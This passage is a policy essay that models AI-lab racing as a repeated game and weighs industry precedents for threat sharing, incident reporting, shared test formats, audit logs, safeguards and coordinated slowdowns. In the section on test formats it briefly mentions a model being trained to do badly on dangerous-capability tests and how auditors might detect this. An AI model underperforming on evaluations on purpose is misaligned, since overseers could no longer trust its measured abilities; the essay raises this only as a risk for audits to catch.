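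Labs compete over many rounds, however, so a lab that cheats now may pay for it later. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is less than 1 because companies prefer to be paid sooner, and because the contest may end before the next round. Suppose each lab holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. If both hold back forever, each gets

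3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A lab that cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If it takes three rounds to detect cheating, the cheat gets 5 three times before the other lab responds:

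5 + 5δ + 5δ² + δ³/(1 − δ).

The same steps now give 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ³. So δ³ must be at least 0.5, and δ at least about 0.79.

Suppose a round is three months, and the labs think there is a 30% chance in each round that the contest will end. If they have no other reason to discount the future, δ is 0.7. Restraint would last if they could detect cheating within one round, but not if detection took three. Restraint would be even more fragile if cheating made a lab more likely to win.

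The calculation assumes that the two labs are identical, payoffs never change, cheating is always detected without false alarms, and neither lab knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Askell and colleagues also warn that real companies cooperate to varying degrees and may be unable to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement, and that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round.

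An enforcer can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. With a penalty of 3, a lab would get 2 for racing alone and −2 if both labs raced. Holding back would then be better whatever the other lab did, even in a single round. Chrome changed the payoffs for certificate authorities in a similar way, by making unlogged certificates nearly worthless.

### Sharing threats and reporting incidents

These games suggest treating each safety task separately. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to cooperation between states and argues that the risks and benefits depend on the area.

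Threat sharing most resembles the disclosure of software flaws. A lab gives up little by telling others about a jailbreak, and it may need their warnings later. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum lack a coordinator. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could take on that role, since it already works with frontier models.

For distillation, the terrorist-content database is a better precedent, because each member decides for itself what to do about a match. A cloud provider that sells several labs' models could also help if it noticed one customer sending similar questions to all of them, though checking for this would raise privacy concerns.

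Incident reporting is harder, because a lab that reports an incident is often admitting a mistake. DigiNotar kept its break-in secret for weeks, and an AI lab might be just as tempted to hide an incident. If only one lab reports its incidents, it gets all the bad publicity. The procedures for disclosing software flaws would still be useful, but someone has to notice when a lab stays silent.

The outside evaluators Amodei proposed in September could do this, since he also wanted them to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

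Insurers could also require prompt reports as a condition of cover. This would work best for ordinary accidents because, as Askell and colleagues point out, an AI disaster might cause more harm than any insurer could pay for.

### Test formats and audit logs

A common test format is the closest match to passkeys. It would specify how to run a safety test and report the result, so an auditor could compare models from different labs. A lab would gain little by using a format that nobody else could read. Askell and colleagues recommended similar work in 2019, including common benchmarks and shared data for safety research.

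Agreeing on a format is much easier than agreeing on a pass mark, because a pass mark could keep a model off the market. A shared format doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right thing. For example, a lab might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) suggests that auditors could detect this by training the model further on the same kind of task and checking how the lab had trained it.

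Passkeys also show how slowly a voluntary format can spread. Governments and large companies could speed up adoption by refusing to buy models without test results in the common format. If the labs launch SAFA, it could write the format.

Audit logs could use the same technique as Certificate Transparency. A lab could record a hash of each model, its test results and the computing power used to train it. If the log used a Merkle tree, outsiders could check that the lab had not secretly changed an old entry, but not that the entry was true or that the lab had recorded every model.

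The larger gap is the lack of a gatekeeper. A visitor's browser has to accept a website's certificate, but a lab can train and use a model internally without showing it to anyone. Cloud providers could refuse to run large training jobs that were missing from the log. Chip makers could keep records of where their chips went, or build chips that recorded how much work they did. Neither could easily tell what a lab was using the computing power for, so someone would still need access to the lab itself to find out.

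### Minimum safeguards

Minimum safeguards might include protection against theft of a model or filters for dangerous biological questions. A lab that skipped them could save money and release sooner, so they need more enforcement than a test format does. The rules for certificates are a better model here because browser makers can reject certificates that break them, whereas the terrorist-content database is a poor model because its members can leave.

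Askell and colleagues mention two other American examples. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. Responsible Care is a similar programme for the chemical industry, but experts generally consider it less successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties.

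SAFA, as the three labs planned it in September, would be closer to Responsible Care. The government has since become more involved. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one became law, SAFA could write detailed standards and the regulator could enforce them, much as in the nuclear industry.

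Cloud providers could act sooner, because each could decide on its own to stop selling models that lack certain safeguards, as Apple did when it rejected long-lived certificates. But the largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, either build frontier models themselves or have invested in labs that do, so they might be reluctant to enforce such a rule. They also could not stop people from downloading open models.

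### Coordinated delay

None of the precedents closely resembles a coordinated delay. The DNS companies delayed only the release of a fix, and the car makers' alleged agreement on a common installation date led to an antitrust case.

A delay would be more like the DNS embargo if it began with a particular danger and ended when the labs had dealt with it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes this kind of pause. But a general slowdown has no such natural limit, and the labs would need an agreed measure, verification and an enforcer.

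The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests several measures. One would require each lab to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a lab that mislabeled other work would have to publish it for its rivals to use. Another option is to bar labs from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

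A lab could try to get around these rules, for instance by selling computing time to an outside company that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and give auditors extensive access to each lab. Cloud providers and chip makers could supply independent figures for each lab's total computing power.

Quick checks would make restraint more likely to last. In the two-firm game, if evaluators could detect cheating in one round instead of three, the discount factor required for restraint would fall from 0.79 to 0.5. Anthropic's evaluators are a start, but they cannot show Anthropic whether its rivals have slowed down.

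The most likely enforcer is a government. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI (Axios). They wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

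One of the three proposals in Congress, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI limit how quickly frontier models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. According to Felstead, METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would grow about 23-fold before the limits applied.

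### Two objections

People are more likely to remember joint projects that worked. Companies publish specifications and press releases for these, while a project that collapses after three meetings may leave no public record. The six cases therefore can't show how often rivals succeed when they try to cooperate, and their success rate shouldn't be used as the odds for AI labs.

Comparisons within a case are more reliable than comparisons between cases, because they involve mostly the same companies. Apple and Google supported a common passkey login years before they let users move their passkeys to other companies' password managers. Most certificate authorities opposed shorter certificate lifetimes until Apple showed that it could impose them alone, though some also changed their minds for other reasons. These contrasts suggest that incentives and enforcement matter, even if the cases are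 unusually successful.

The other objection is that AI labs compete on their models' abilities, which a slowdown would restrain. This is a strong objection to using passkeys or exposure notification as precedents for a delay. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so the pressure to keep going extends well beyond the labs. The objection is much weaker when the cases are used as precedents for a common test format, because a lab can adopt one and still compete as hard as before.

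A lab also gains less by racing when being first matters less. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes do better. If cheating alone were worth 4 instead of 5, sustaining restraint would require a discount factor of only (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. But Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because a small lead is worth more to them.

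Labs can compete on safety too. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Recruits may well persuade a lab to let in outside evaluators but are much less likely to persuade it to give up its lead.
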